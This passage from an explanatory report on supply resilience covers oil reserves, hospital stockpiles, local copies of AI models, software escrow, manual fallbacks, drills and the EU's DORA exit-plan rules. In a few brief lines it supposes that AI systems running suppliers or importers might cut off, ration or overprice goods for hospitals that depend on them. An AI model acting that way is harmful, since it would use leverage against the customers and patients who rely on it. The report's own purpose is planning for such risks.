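America's oil reserve has had similar trouble. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) found a growing backlog of maintenance on the reserve's ageing pumps, wells and pipes. Congress has repeatedly ordered sales of oil to raise money for other purposes, and has not set a current target for how much the reserve should hold. The reserve fell from 413 million barrels in December 2025 to about 284 million by October 2026, its lowest level since 1982, with more deliveries out of it to come. The energy secretary has warned that draining it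 too far could damage the underground salt caverns that store the oil.

Refilling a reserve takes much longer than emptying it. The American reserve is designed to release oil about six times faster than it can take oil in, so oil released in 100 days at full speed would take about 600 days to replace. In 2026 the strait effectively closed a second time within weeks of the ceasefire, too soon for much of the oil to have been replaced.

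A hospital that has used up its 180-day stock might have to refill it from the same manufacturer that cut it off. If the manufacturer will sell only 5 percent more than the hospital uses, rebuilding the stock would take 180 ÷ 0.05 = 3,600 days, or almost ten years. The manufacturer could describe the limit as fair rationing, and in a general shortage it might be. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China had warned foreign companies against stockpiling rare earths and was limiting the amounts it approved to keep them from doing so.

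A hospital should therefore build its stock while relations are good, and keep enough for a second cutoff. It should also own the goods. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) quotes a consultant who expects the state oil companies of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi to store more oil near their customers. That would help if someone blocked the Strait of Hormuz again, but not if the companies refused to sell. The Swiss system would have a similar weakness if AI systems came to run the importers that own the stocks, although the government could seize the goods because they are in Switzerland.

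### Can a hospital store software or expertise?

Oil stored in a cavern for ten years still burns, but a live software service has to keep producing new output. The delivery company's system makes a schedule each morning from that day's orders and traffic, so last month's schedules are useless today. A pharmacist's judgment about a patient who has just arrived can't be stored either. An organization can store only the means to produce these things, such as a program, a computer or a trained person's skill.

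The hospital could keep a copy of an AI model on its own machines. As with the Pentagon's copies of Claude, the developer could not switch it off remotely. The copy would not run out, but it would go out of date. A model that types up doctors' notes might remain useful for years, while one that warns about dangerous drug combinations could become unsafe within months unless staff could add new drugs to its reference list. The hospital would also need its own chips and electricity, people who could run the system, and a licence that stayed valid during a dispute.

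The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude and could keep using it in the meantime. If a hospital's supplier ended its service overnight, the hospital would need its backup to work for seven months, or perhaps longer, because it has less money and fewer engineers than the Pentagon.

Software escrow is another option. The developer deposits its source code with an independent company, which gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt, stops supporting the software or, less commonly, does something else named in the contract. Quadrupling the price would not normally trigger a release. The code may also be out of date, or impossible to turn into a working program without tools the developer kept. The hospital can reduce these risks by having the escrow company build the program from every deposit and by making a refusal to renew on the old terms a trigger for release. An AI-run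 supplier would have to deposit its models too. Even then, the hospital would need someone to repair the code, and it might have only weeks to find them.

Manual procedures are more like Switzerland's heating oil, because they keep a different way of doing the job in reserve. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, which let them stay open and treat urgent cases, but they cancelled many appointments. Within a week the attackers handed over a key to unlock the data, yet the service needed four months, until September 21, to restore all its servers. A later review by the accounting firm PwC found that the service had no written recovery plan for an attack on this scale.

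Regular drills make all these backups more dependable. A hospital could switch off its records system for a weekend every few months and count how many patients it could still treat. It could then compare how long it could keep going with how long it would need to move to another system. Staff would also keep some of the skills that people can lose when AI does the work. Netflix goes further and uses a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that keep running when servers fail. A hospital would have to be much more careful, because a badly planned drill could harm patients.

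### Exit plans and the law

The European Union requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 17, 2025. For services that support critical functions, a firm must have a written exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it regularly. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

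The transition period in a contract works like a reserve. If a bank needs twelve months to change cloud providers and the contract guarantees six, its exit plan is inadequate, however carefully written. Exit plans can also conflict. If a hundred banks name the same rival provider as their alternative, it might not have room for all of them in the same month.

Early results are mostly about paperwork. In a 2024 trial, European regulators checked nearly 1,000 firms' lists of their technology contracts, and only 6.5 percent passed every check. Most of the other lists had only a few kinds of error, but a firm without an accurate list of its suppliers will struggle to plan for losing one. In November 2025 the regulators named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which brought them under direct EU oversight. Neither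 the trial nor the November decision shows how many large banks could leave one of these companies on schedule.

The regulators can fine a critical supplier that doesn't cooperate up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 0.5 percent of a year's revenue, which a supplier with enough to gain might be willing to pay. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier, but this threat is credible only if the banks can switch to an alternative.

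DORA doesn't apply to hospitals. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires many of them to have backups and emergency plans, but it covers leaving a supplier in much less detail. A health ministry could copy DORA's rules and also require hospitals to show in a drill that their reserves would outlast the move to a new supplier, which DORA doesn't require. Small hospitals would probably need public money to comply, since they would have to pay for stock, spare machines and staff time before anything had gone wrong.
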